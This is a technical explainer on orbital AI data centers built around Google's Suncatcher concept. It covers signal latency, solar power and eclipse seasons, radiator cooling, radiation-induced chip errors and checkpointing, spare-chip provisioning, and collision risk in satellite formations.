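Google's dawn-dusk orbit is far from places where it is noon or midnight, especially near the equator. Troch and colleagues calculated round-trip signal times to a cluster at an altitude of 650 kilometers. Through a communications constellation, the trip takes 5.4 milliseconds for a user directly below the orbit and about 80 for a user 10,000 kilometers away. Using fiber to a distant ground station instead, the second user would wait about 150 milliseconds. A relay in geostationary orbit would take about 520 milliseconds wherever the user is. Queues and detours would add to all of these times.

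Most people would not notice an 80-millisecond delay in a conversation. The answer starts later, but its tokens then arrive at the normal pace. Controlling a robot from orbit would be harder, because the robot may need to react within that time.

Delay can also be a problem for AI agents, even on long jobs that nobody is waiting for. A coding agent may read a file, run a test and use the result to decide what to do next, and each action can require a round trip if the files and tools are on Earth. One hundred round trips in a row would add 8 seconds at 80 milliseconds each, compared with half a second from directly below the satellite. Troch and colleagues recommend keeping the model and its most frequently used tools close together. An operator could send the files to the satellite at the start and run the tests there, but the satellite would then need ordinary processors and storage as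 well as its AI chips.

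## Power and cooling on each satellite

A satellite's solar panels convert a fifth to a third of incoming sunlight into electricity. The chips, lasers and control systems use that electricity, and nearly all of it becomes heat, because computing stores almost no energy. Heat pipes carry the heat from the chips to radiators, which send it into space as infrared light. The satellite warms up until it gives off as much energy as it takes in, and the chips must work at the temperature it reaches.

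### Sizing the solar panels

Van Berkel assumes about 1,300 watts of sunlight per square meter and solar cells that convert 30 percent of it to electricity, or roughly 400 watts per square meter. At that rate, a 100-kilowatt satellite needs 250 square meters of panels, a little less than the area of a doubles tennis court.

That figure is optimistic. Panels with the less efficient cells that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assumed for the Starlink v2 mini produce about 270 watts per square meter, so 100 kilowatts would take about 370 square meters. Cells that convert 30 percent of sunlight to electricity exist, but they cost far more than ordinary silicon cells.

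Both estimates use the total output of new panels. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, starts from the power that reaches the chips. Each megawatt for the chips takes 5,640 square meters of panels, or 564 square meters for 100 kilowatts. The area allows for powering the satellite's other equipment, recharging its batteries and the aging of the panels, so the chips still have full power at the end of the satellite's life.

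### Three months of eclipses

Google describes the power supply in a dawn-dusk orbit as nearly continuous. That is accurate over a whole year, but the interruptions all come in one season.

The orbit avoids the Earth's shadow as long as the Sun stays close to a line at right angles to the orbital plane. For an orbit at altitude h around a planet of radius R, the largest angle θ that keeps the whole orbit in sunlight follows from:

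cos θ = R / (R + h)

At an altitude of 650 kilometers, a satellite stays in sunlight for its whole orbit only when the Sun is within about 25 degrees of the line perpendicular to the orbital plane. At one of the solstices, the Sun is about 31 degrees from that line, so the satellite passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit for several weeks before and after that solstice.

*Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (Cooper and Nikas, 2026) calculates when a satellite in Google's orbit would pass through Earth's shadow. The eclipse season lasts 87 days, and the longest passes take 19.7 minutes of an orbit of about 98 minutes. The satellite spends 338 hours a year in shadow and about 96 percent of the year in sunlight. The season runs from early November to early February if the satellite crosses the equator northward at dawn, and from early May to early August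 if it crosses northward at dusk. Google has not said which it would choose.

The calculation is reliable. It treats the shadow as a cylinder, but when Cooper and Nikas simulated other orbits with a detailed model of gravity and the shadow's true shape, the yearly totals changed by at most 23 hours. The method also reproduces the eclipse seasons of three solar observatories. For NASA's IRIS, which flies at 620 to 670 kilometers, it gives a season from November 7 to February 3, and the operators report no eclipses from the start of February to the end of October.

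A satellite would need 33 kilowatt-hours from its batteries to keep 100 kilowatts of equipment running through the longest shadow, which lasts 19.7 minutes. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates 9.6 to 19.2 tonnes of batteries per megawatt for the longest eclipse in geostationary orbit, which lasts 69 minutes. Scaling this down to 100 kilowatts and 19.7 minutes gives 270 to 550 kilograms. Van Berkel lists a whole Starlink V3 satellite, with the same power, at 2,000 kilograms.

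The real weight might be higher, because the batteries would discharge about 1,300 times a year, far more often than in geostationary orbit, and designers usually add capacity to slow the wear. The panels would also have to be about a quarter larger, because they would have only 78 minutes of sunlight to run the chips and recharge the batteries.

Pausing the chips while the satellite is in Earth's shadow would reduce the year's computing time by less than 4 percent. For most work, that is better than making the satellite much heavier. A small battery would still have to power the control systems, the heaters and the memory that holds unfinished work. NPR reports that the orbit eliminates the need for heavy batteries, which is correct only if the chips pause or slow down during the months when the satellite passes through the shadow.

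All the satellites in a cluster would enter Earth's shadow at nearly the same time, so they could not take over one another's work. But other clusters, farther along the same orbit, would be in sunlight. If an operator spaced many clusters evenly around the orbit, only about a fifth would be in shadow at any moment, even at the worst time of year.

A higher orbit would shorten the eclipse season. Cooper and Nikas find 74 days of eclipses at 800 kilometers, and from about 1,400 kilometers upward eclipses can be avoided entirely. However, a higher orbit would also lengthen signal delays and make launches more expensive.

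### Why a cold vacuum is a poor cooler

On Earth, a data center cools its chips by moving air or water past them to carry away the heat. Empty space is about 3 kelvin (−270 °C), but like the vacuum in the wall of a flask that keeps coffee hot, it contains almost nothing that could carry heat away.

A satellite can therefore lose heat only as infrared radiation. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

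P = ε σ A T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the radiating surface in square meters and T is its temperature in kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates. It is 1 for a perfect radiator and around 0.9 for a good radiator coating.

A perfect radiator at 370 kelvin (97 degrees Celsius) emits 1,063 watts per square meter. A chip with a surface of 10 square centimeters would radiate only about 1 watt, although it may produce several hundred watts of heat. That heat has to spread over a much larger surface before it can leave the satellite.

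Van Berkel calculates the radiator area needed for 40 kilowatts of heat, a higher estimate for the Starlink v2 mini than Google's 28. At 370 kelvin, radiating this heat takes about 38 square meters of surface, or a flat plate of 19 square meters that radiates from both sides. At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, it would take 87 square meters of surface.

These figures leave out the heat that a radiator absorbs from its surroundings. If q is the absorbed heat per square meter, the radiator can get rid of only:

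P = A × (ε σ T⁴ − q)

The Sun would be the largest source of heat. Direct sunlight delivers more power per square meter than a radiator gives off even at 370 kelvin, so the radiators have to be edge-on to the Sun or shaded by the solar panels. This is fairly easy in a dawn-dusk orbit, where the Sun stays on one side of the satellite.

Infrared from the Earth is harder to avoid. The planet emits about 240 watts per square meter on average. A radiator parallel to the solar panels is perpendicular to the ground, so at an altitude of 650 kilometers each square meter of the radiator receives about a quarter of that, or 58 watts.

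Heat from nearby satellites hardly matters at Google's spacing. A neighbor 100 meters away, with 250 square meters of radiator at 330 kelvin facing the satellite directly, would add about 5 watts per square meter. In Google's flat grid, the satellites are almost edge-on to one another, which makes the effect even smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention blocked heat as a concern only for denser formations.

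The table gives the surface area needed to radiate 40 kilowatts, first in the ideal case and then with an emissivity of 0.9 and the Earth's heat included. A plate that radiates from both sides needs half the area shown.

| Radiator temperature | 40 kW, ideal | 40 kW, with corrections | 100 kW, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 87 m² | 111 m² | 277 m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 59 m² | 72 m² | 181 m² |
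| 350 K (77 °C) | 47 m² | 56 m² | 140 m² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 38 m² | 44 m² | 111 m² |

### Hotter radiators and chip temperatures

The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so making it 1 percent hotter reduces the area it needs by about 4 percent. A smaller radiator is lighter, so designers have a strong reason to run it hot. But the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it, so a hotter radiator requires hotter chips. According to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, hotter chips wear out sooner, waste more power as leakage current, and have less margin for finishing each step on time.

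Van Berkel takes the 370 kelvin from Elon Musk, who wrote that AI chips are designed to operate at that temperature. For simplicity, van Berkel ignores the drop in temperature between chip and radiator. If the drop were 40 degrees, the radiator would be at 330 kelvin, and the corrected area for 40 kilowatts would be 72 square meters instead of 44. Guo and colleagues cite a more cautious estimate of 4 square meters of two-sided panel for every 4 kilowatts at 45 degrees Celsius. At that rate, 40 kilowatts would require 40 square meters of panel, about twice van Berkel's 19.

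Van Berkel also compared the calculation with pictures of the Starlink v2 mini, whose radiators look two to three times smaller than calculated. One possible reason is that the satellite produces less than 40 kilowatts, which Google's lower estimate supports. Van Berkel concludes that cooling without pumps "looks plausible" for 100 kilowatts, but the conclusion is based on a simple formula and pictures, not a thermal design.

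A light radiator tends to be cooler than the chips, because heat must spread sideways through a thin sheet and the parts far from the pipes stay cool. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* describes a radiator 2 meters by 3 meters for each 2 kilowatts, with the electronics kept at about 80 degrees Celsius. A perfect surface at that temperature would need only a little over 2 square meters to reject the same heat. Each radiator weighs only about 5 kilograms. Fifty of them, enough for 100 kilowatts, would weigh about 250 kilograms but cover 300 square meters, a larger area than van Berkel's solar panels.

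### Whether heat rules out the idea

Many people's first objection to data centers in space is that they would overheat. Brandon Lucia, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that more computing means "dumping more heat into the confined environment inside of the satellite."

Longest Path Search's blog post *Cooling in space* (2026) concludes that cooling is not a fundamental limit. Solar power and radiated heat both grow in proportion to area, so making the satellite larger does not worsen the balance between them. The post calculates that a radiator at 330 kelvin would need only about 22 percent of the area behind the solar panels.

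The post's conclusion that the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels holds up better than its estimate of how much smaller. The post assumes panels that produce only 150 watts per square meter. At van Berkel's figure of 400 watts, there would be more heat to remove per square meter of panel, and the radiators would need about 60 percent of the panels' area. Turyshev, who is much more skeptical of orbital data centers, arrives at 2,500 square meters of radiator per megawatt, or 44 percent of the panel area.

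A simple heat balance also shows that a satellite able to spread its heat evenly over its panels would stay cool enough for its chips, whatever its size. A thin, flat plate that faces the Sun and radiates equally well from both sides settles at about 331 kelvin, or 58 degrees Celsius. The Earth's infrared raises this to about 65 degrees. Using some of the sunlight to run chips doesn't change the result, because that energy also becomes heat.

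It is difficult to spread the heat without adding much weight. Turyshev estimates that panels, batteries and radiators together weigh 29.4 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches the chips, or about 2.9 tonnes for 100 kilowatts. Musk has spoken of satellites that provide 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, including everything else on board. Turyshev's figure is for a generic satellite, and a company that builds thousands may reduce it considerably, but these parts alone would have to weigh about two-thirds less to fit within Musk's target for the whole satellite.

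Li and colleagues point out that an AI chip can develop hot spots even when the satellite's average temperature is safe. The parts that multiply numbers, the stacked memory and the voltage regulators each concentrate heat in a small area. Engineers need to know where on the chip each kind of work produces heat, and software may have to spread the work accordingly.

### Fifteen minutes at a time

Google's first satellite will run its four TPUs for only 15 minutes at a time because it can remove only so much heat, according to NPR. The chips will run a version of Gemma, one of Google's openly available language models. The satellite has about a kilowatt of solar power (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest components on board.

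Such a time limit means the chips produce heat faster than the radiators can remove it. The excess warms the metal around the chips during a run, and the chips must then stop until the radiators have cooled it. If the chips produced a kilowatt of heat and none of it escaped, a 15-minute run would release 900 kilojoules, enough to warm 25 kilograms of aluminum by 40 degrees Celsius. Google has not published the chips' heat output or how long they must pause between runs, so the share of time they can work is unknown.

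The limit probably comes more from this particular satellite than from physics. By the corrected formula, a radiator at 330 kelvin could continuously remove a kilowatt of heat with about 1.8 square meters of surface, or a two-sided plate of less than 1 square meter. But Google put its chips into a ready-made satellite that Planet had designed for other work, which left less freedom to arrange the radiators and route heat to them. Engineers can use the satellite to check Google's thermal calculations, but not to learn whether a purpose-built satellite could run its chips without a break. The check matters because a vacuum chamber on the ground only partly reproduces the conditions in orbit.

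Li and colleagues found that heat and available energy limited how much computing the Chinese satellite BUPT-1 could do in orbit, regardless of its processors' rated speed. In another test, heat forced the system to interrupt a model that handles images and text. When a long job is interrupted, the software has to save the model's unfinished work and restore it later. An operator who pauses chips during eclipses would need the same kind of software.

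### Google's remedies

Google calls cooling "a crucial research challenge," but its technical paper gives the subject only a few sentences. In it, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest improving the materials between the chip and its cooling hardware and the means of carrying heat to the radiators.

No two solid surfaces fit together perfectly, so engineers fill the gap between a chip and its cooling plate with a thin layer of paste, metal or soft sheeting. This layer resists the flow of heat. Across a layer of paste 0.1 millimeters thick, with a typical conductivity of 5 watts per meter per kelvin, the temperature falls by 10 degrees when 50 watts pass through each square centimeter. A material that conducts twice as well would cut the drop to 5 degrees. The radiator could then run 5 degrees hotter without making the chip hotter, which would reduce the radiator's area by about 6 percent.

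Google plans to use heat pipes to carry the heat onward. A heat pipe is a sealed tube that contains a little liquid. The liquid evaporates at the hot end, and the vapor flows to the cool end, where it condenses and releases its heat. A porous lining, or wick, then draws the liquid back to the hot end, as a paper towel soaks up water. The pipe has no moving parts and uses no electricity, which is why Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer passive methods for hardware that nobody can repair.

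Wicks can move only so much liquid over a given distance, so heat pipes become less practical as radiators grow. Large spacecraft usually pump a coolant through their radiators instead. The tether design, for example, circulates water with small pumps. Pumps can carry heat much farther, but they use power, wear out and shake the satellite, which makes its lasers harder to aim. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* adds that spare pumps, valves and replaceable panels make a cooling system heavier. Google has not said how large a satellite it expects to cool with heat pipes alone.

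In the long run, Google wants to combine the solar panel, chips and radiator into one unit, as phone makers combined many separate circuits into one chip. Each chip would be close to the cells that power it and the surface that cools it, so its heat would travel at most about a meter.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) develops this idea for a 16-megawatt satellite that would be made of thousands of such panels and fold to fit on one Starship rocket. According to the paper, the back of each panel would stay below 24 degrees Celsius at 600 kilometers under nearly ideal conditions, compared with 58 to 65 degrees for a plain plate. To stay that cool, the panel would have to reflect a lot of sunlight or keep the solar cells' heat on the sunny side. Chips could work at either temperature, so the design does not depend on the lower figure.

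The paper also assumes that a dawn-dusk orbit has no eclipses. Cooper and Nikas find 379 hours of shadow a year at 600 kilometers. Thin panels store little heat, so their temperature would fall quickly in each shadow and rise again afterward. Such swings strain the solder joints that hold the chips in place.

An integrated panel would also move the chips farther apart. A chip that uses 500 watts needs 1.25 to 1.9 square meters of solar panel, so neighboring chips would be more than a meter apart instead of a few centimeters. Copper wires weaken the fastest signals too much over several meters, so a satellite with dozens of chips would need optical links on board as well as laser links to other satellites.

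## Radiation, data errors and chips that cannot be repaired

The atmosphere shields data centers on the ground from most space radiation. At 650 kilometers, fast protons and heavier particles pass through a satellite's walls and into its chips. Many satellites use chips hardened against radiation, but van Berkel rules these out for AI because they cost more, run slower and are several generations behind ordinary chips. Google wants to fly its ordinary TPUs and deal with the errors that radiation causes. It also has to plan for chips that break, because nobody will be there to replace them.

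### Slow damage and sudden errors

Some radiation damage builds up over years as passing particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers. This charge changes the voltage at which transistors switch and lets current leak. Engineers measure the total dose of radiation in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material.

A single particle can also cause an immediate error. It leaves a track of loose charge, and if the track crosses a memory cell or a working circuit, a 0 can become a 1. The chip usually still works, and its next calculation is correct. The effect depends on where the particle hits. Memory with error-correcting codes stores extra bits that let it correct a single wrong bit and detect most larger errors. A hit in the control circuits can freeze the chip or crash the computer.

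A radiation hit in the circuits that multiply and add may have no effect except a wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption, because the hardware reports no error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of such faults in a graphics chip (GPU), the kind most AI companies use. Only a minority of the corrupted results had just one wrong bit. Other results became zero, infinity or a code meaning "not a number".

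### Google's proton test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested a Trillium, the sixth generation of TPU, and its host server, the ordinary computer that supplies it with data. They used a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. A large heatsink covered the top of the chip, so they aimed the beam from below. The protons lost some of their energy passing through a millimeter of aluminum, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board.

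The TPU ran three kinds of programs in the beam. The first wrote patterns to the high-bandwidth memory (the stacks of memory chips next to the processor) and read them back. The second kept the processor multiplying but hardly used that memory. The third ran a complete transformer, the type of AI model behind chatbots.

Google's researchers used standard software to calculate that a chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum would absorb about 150 rad a year in the planned orbit, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. At full strength, the beam delivered that much in 45 seconds. The memory tests began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, the equivalent of 13 years in orbit. A single chip received 15,000 rad, the equivalent of a century in orbit, and still ran the other tests correctly. The researchers found no permanent failure due to the dose.

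Slow damage therefore looks manageable, provided the satellite carries enough shielding. Aluminum 10 millimeters thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a closed box half a meter on each side would weigh about 40 kilograms, or 7 percent of the mass of a Starlink v2 mini, though other parts of a satellite also block some radiation.

Thinner shielding would save weight but use up the safety margin. For a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers, Turyshev roughly estimates a dose of 5,000 rad in five years behind 3.5 millimeters of aluminum. At that rate, the memory would reach 2,000 rad after two years. Google's long-term idea of integrated panels would make shielding harder, because each chip would need its own shield. Two plates 10 centimeters square, one on each side of a chip, would weigh about half a kilogram.

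### How often errors would occur in orbit

Single-particle errors are a bigger problem than the accumulated dose. Silent errors occurred once per 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the program, and about once per 17 rad on average. At 150 rad a year, each chip would have about nine silent errors a year. The table applies the same calculation to the other faults and to 10,000 chips. It assumes one host for every four TPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives that ratio for Ironwood, the generation after Trillium.

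| Fault | Dose per event | Rate for one chip or host | Rate for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | about 17 rad | 9 a year | one every 6 minutes |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 a year | one every 15 minutes |
| Host crash | 450 rad (processor), 400 rad (memory) | 0.7 a year | one every 5 hours |
| Chip crash | 5,000 rad | one in 33 years | one every 29 hours |

A cluster of 81 satellites with 32 chips each would have about 2,600 chips. A silent error would occur every 23 minutes, and a fault would stop a program about once an hour.

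These rates seem plausible next to measurements of ordinary memory. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) estimates about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flipped bits per bit per day in low orbit. At that rate, a chip with 128 megabytes of on-chip memory, as Ironwood has, would have about 200 flipped bits a year. That is about 20 times Google's rate of silent errors, but many flipped bits do no harm because the program overwrites them before using them.

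### Errors in answers to users

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate one silent error in about 3 million inferences if a chip completes one inference per second. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so nine errors per chip per year is about one in 3.5 million, close to their estimate. If a long chatbot answer takes eight chips 10 seconds, an error would occur during about one answer in 45,000. Language models make mistakes for other reasons far more often than that, so the researchers are probably right that the rate is acceptable for inference.

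This estimate assumes that each error affects only one answer. An error in the stored model could spoil every answer until someone reloads it. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports a proton test in which a small image-recognition system, still running at its normal speed, assigned 39 images in a row to a category that did not occur in the test images.

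All nine faults in that test began under a wide beam that hit the memory and other parts of the board as well as the processor. None began under a narrow beam centered on the processor, which suggests that the surrounding parts need checking too. An operator could regularly check the stored model against a checksum, a short number calculated from the original, and reload any part that had changed.

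### Errors during training

Training is more vulnerable because the chips share their results after every step, so one wrong number can spread to every copy of the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. To find the faulty machine, engineers had to work out which server held those parameters.

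Google already deals with silent errors on the ground. When it trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, its software immediately repeated any step whose results looked suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the software repeated about 0.25 percent of steps and found real corruption in 6 percent of those, or about one step in 6,700 overall. If a step takes 20 seconds, as in Meta's largest runs, 10,000 chips in orbit would have a silent error about once every 18 steps.

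Repeating every affected step would add about 6 percent to the training time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) tests a method for detecting the errors. The method monitors the statistics of the program that updates the model and repeats the latest step when they look abnormal. The checks slowed each step by at most about 1 percent, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the artificial faults began only about once every 100 steps.

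No method of this kind catches every error, because a small one may not change the statistics enough to notice. Doing every calculation twice would reveal nearly all errors but would halve the cluster's useful output. Running checks when the chips would otherwise sit idle would reduce output less. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this on tens of thousands of chips.

An operator should also respond to errors differently in orbit. On the ground, silent errors often come from a few defective machines. Meta traced 37 interruptions from silent errors and other numerical faults to seven servers, and Google removes a TPU from a job once it starts making such errors. In orbit, radiation would cause errors in healthy chips at random, so an operator that removed each chip after one error would soon have none left.

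Ironwood's built-in checks are better suited to the ground than to orbit. The chip's circuits use idle moments to repeat a random sample of operations and compare the results, so the checks don't slow it down. These checks have found defective chips that passed every other test, because a defective chip makes errors repeatedly. A particle usually causes a single error, which a random sample would probably miss.

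### What interruptions cost

Uncorrectable memory errors are detected, but they stop the program. Together with the crashes, they would interrupt a job on 10,000 chips every 14 or 15 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect an interruption from any cause every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs on the ground. Radiation alone would therefore interrupt the cluster in orbit more often than all causes combined would interrupt a ground system ten times its size.

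To limit the loss, the chips regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which they can resume. Turyshev's formula for the share of time lost is:

Lost share = C / T + R × (r + T / 2)

C is the time to save a checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints, R the rate of interruptions and r the time to recover. On average, an interruption comes halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys T / 2 of work. The formula holds only when the losses are fairly small.

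Suppose saving a checkpoint takes 5 seconds and recovery takes 30. With a checkpoint every 90 seconds, the chips would spend 5.6 percent of their time saving and lose another 8.6 percent to interruptions, about 14 percent in total. With hourly checkpoints, the job would hardly advance, because an interruption would usually come before the next checkpoint.

Recovery time matters just as much. Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart a job on 100,000 GPUs, which would leave only 8 minutes of training out of every 18. Meta therefore divided the GPUs into groups, so that only the group with the fault restarts while the others keep training. This raised the share of useful training time from 44 to 80 percent.

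Hardware failures interrupted the training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour, but each interruption lost only tens of seconds because Google's system continued with fewer chips while the affected group recovered. The TPUs spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. Similar software would make training in orbit feasible despite the radiation, though perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the computing time would be lost. This estimate assumes that Google's beam results apply in orbit.

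### What the beam test leaves out

A proton beam reproduces only part of the radiation in orbit. Cosmic rays also include heavier particles, such as iron nuclei, which are much rarer but leave far more charge along their path. They can flip several neighboring bits at once or trigger latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that can destroy it unless the power is cut quickly. Google found no permanent damage from protons, but that does not rule out latch-up from heavier particles.

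The error rate would also vary widely around its average. The inner radiation belt comes closest to the Earth over the South Atlantic, where satellites in low orbit receive much of their proton exposure. A cluster would have many errors during the few minutes it spends there, then few for a long time. Because the passes are predictable, an operator could save a checkpoint before each one or pause training.

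Solar storms are harder to plan for. According to *Safe-NEureka*, an extreme storm can raise the rate of flipped bits in geostationary orbit to about two million times its quiet level. The Earth's magnetic field protects low orbits much better, but it is weakest as a shield near the poles, where Google's satellites would pass on every orbit. A storm would affect all of Google's clusters at about the same time, so the operator could not avoid it by moving work to another cluster.

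Google has tested only one generation of TPU and exposed only one chip to the highest dose. Individual chips differ, and newer generations may be more sensitive to radiation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips used to become less sensitive as their parts shrank, but that this trend does not continue in the newest manufacturing processes. Newer chips also have more memory: Trillium has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and Ironwood has 192. With the same sensitivity per gigabyte, an Ironwood chip would have about 20 uncorrectable errors a year, compared with 3.4 for Trillium.

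### Other AI chips in orbit

Results from orbit are encouraging but provide little information about error rates. Li and colleagues ran two small commercial AI accelerators on the BUPT-1 satellite for several months at an altitude of about 490 kilometers. Radiation did not limit how much the accelerators could compute.

*Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an Nvidia Jetson, a small AI computer, that spent a year in low orbit. The researchers found no corrupted files and noticed no radiation effects, but they did not test whether the graphics chip calculated correctly. The storage drive had been on for only about 45 hours. At the rate Google measured for a TPU, the chance of at least one silent error in that time would be about 1 in 20.

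Starcloud has flown a much more powerful chip, Nvidia's H100, which is common in data centers. Sun and colleagues count Starcloud's satellite as early evidence that computing in orbit is feasible, but they give no error rates. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August 2026 to run inference in orbit (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). Radiation is less of a problem for inference than for training, because inference tolerates errors better. Google's own satellite should provide the first radiation measurements for TPUs in orbit, which Rojas lists as one of its purposes.

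### Spare chips instead of technicians

Chips also fail for reasons other than radiation. In Google's data centers, technicians replace failed TPUs. For orbit, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest "redundant provisioning", or launching more chips than the work requires, but they do not estimate how many more.

Meta recorded 2.3 training interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a system of about 32,000 GPUs, or 0.84 per server per year. GPU faults, mostly in the GPUs' memory, caused about 32 percent of these. By a rough estimate that assumes the usual eight GPUs per server, about 3.3 percent of the GPUs would have such a fault each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody could make repairs, 15 percent of the chips would be dead after five years. An operator who wanted 10,000 working chips at the end would have to launch about 11,800.

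Many faults are not permanent. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a Korean system with 504 GPUs. For most of the error types the GPUs reported, the remedy was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, all of which an operator can do by radio. Failures also tend to concentrate in a few machines. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

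The 3.3 percent, however, excludes the hardware around the chip. Jouppi and colleagues call the host computer the main threat to availability in Google's systems, because four TPUs stop working when it fails. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, including many failures that only the manufacturer could repair. Launch vibration and repeated temperature changes may cause more failures in orbit. The table therefore includes two higher rates.

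| Chips lost per year | Still working after five years | Extra chips needed for full capacity at the end | Average capacity over five years without spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 85% | 18% | 92% |
| 10% | 61% | 65% | 79% |
| 20% | 37% | 172% | 63% |

At the lowest rate, an operator might accept the losses, which would reduce total computing by only 8 percent. At 20 percent a year, spares would cost more than the original chips, and a longer mission would make little sense. These figures do not include the loss of whole satellites.

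Spares also have to be in the right place. An Ironwood system has 9,216 TPUs and can run four jobs on 2,048 TPUs each, which leaves 1,024 spares. Optical switches can connect these spares wherever they are in the building. In orbit, a spare on another satellite could not use the power and cooling of the satellite with the broken chip, so each satellite should carry its own spares.

Small groups of chips need proportionally more spares because the share that fails varies more by chance from one group to another. If 3.3 percent of chips fail each year, a satellite would have to start with 42 to have a 95 percent chance of 32 working ones after five years. That is 31 percent extra, compared with 18 percent for a large shared pool.

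Spares would add less to the satellite's weight than these percentages suggest. A spare that stays off until another chip fails needs no solar panels or radiators of its own, and these account for much of the weight of computing in orbit. It still needs shielding, wiring and a way to carry off its heat, and Google would have to pay for a chip that may never run.

Switching to a spare also has to work without anyone on site. In Lablup's records, automatic restarts got a job running again in only 4 of 12 cases. Manual recovery worked even less often, 12.5 percent of the time, so automation alone doesn't explain the failures. An operator on the ground can eventually remove a faulty server, but a satellite needs switches that can disconnect any broken part.

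Even a chip that never fails loses value as better ones appear. Turyshev calculates that if 10 percent of satellites fail each year, computing over a five-year mission costs about 27 percent more than it would with satellites that never fail. If new chips also deliver 20 percent more computing per watt each year, the cost rises by 93 percent relative to the latest hardware. Chips in data centers on the ground also become outdated, but their owners can replace them, whereas a satellite keeps its original chips until it leaves orbit.

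## Collisions, debris and disposal

Satellites that fly 100 to 200 meters apart can hit one another, and debris from outside the cluster can hit them too. A satellite that fails inside the cluster usually drifts toward its neighbors at a few centimeters per second, and its position is known. Debris arrives at about 10 kilometers per second, and most pieces are too small to track.

### When a satellite stops steering

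A failed satellite stays close to its assigned place at first because its orbit is still nearly right. It then drifts away because air and sunlight now push it differently from its neighbors, and it could hit another satellite on its way out of the cluster. If the difference in drag equals that produced by a 20-degree tilt of the panels at average solar activity, then by McKeen and Manchester's formula the satellite would be 35 meters out of place after 3.7 hours and about 1.5 kilometers after a day, probably outside the cluster.

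To estimate that danger, McKeen and Manchester simulated three kinds of satellite failure, running each 2,000 times for several cluster layouts. In the first, the satellite keeps its panels toward the Sun but stops correcting its position. In the second, it is stuck facing a random direction. In the third, it fails during a maneuver and is left with an unwanted speed of 5 centimeters per second. They also simulated all 81 satellites losing control at once. They counted a close approach whenever the centers of two satellites came within 35 meters, the wingspan of their model satellite.

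In Google's flat layout, a drifting satellite came too close to a neighbor within hours. Nearly every trial had a close approach within five days.

### Orbits that miss one another

A formation is passively safe if its satellites miss one another even when nobody steers them. Google's flat grid is not passively safe, because neighbors regularly fly directly behind one another, and satellites drift mostly in that direction. McKeen and Manchester's turning grid is safer because its satellites also swing to the side, so they never line up this way.

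The table shows the share of trials with no close approach in five days, and the velocity change an average satellite needs over three years at average solar activity.

| Layout | Satellites | One fails, still facing the Sun | One fails, facing a random direction | One fails during a maneuver | All fail | Velocity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's flat grid | 81 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 22 m/s |
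| Turning grid | 81 | 85% | 96% | 77% | 99.6% | 78 m/s |
| Turning grid with smaller sideways swings | 81 | 86% | 96% | 71% | 99.4% | 71 m/s |
| Single line | 21 | 97% | 99% | 83% | 100% | 117 m/s |

If a satellite in the turning grid fails but still faces the Sun, the operator has 1.6 days before the chance of a close approach reaches 1 percent. A satellite stuck facing a random direction is slightly less dangerous, because stronger drag usually carries it past its neighbors sooner. If the whole cluster loses control, the operator has 6.5 days, because the satellites drift in similar ways. The risk then rises quickly, and half of the clusters have had a close approach by the eighth day.

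A failure during a maneuver leaves far less time. If the unwanted 5 centimeters per second points forward, the satellite drifts almost 900 meters in a single orbit. The model's thruster would produce that speed in under three minutes if it failed to switch off. The chance of a close approach reaches 1 percent after 23 minutes. A neighbor that fired its thruster for about two minutes would take a quarter of an orbit, or 24 minutes, to move 35 meters to the side. Firing continuously would get it there in about eight minutes, so the satellites would have about a quarter of an hour to notice the failure and react.

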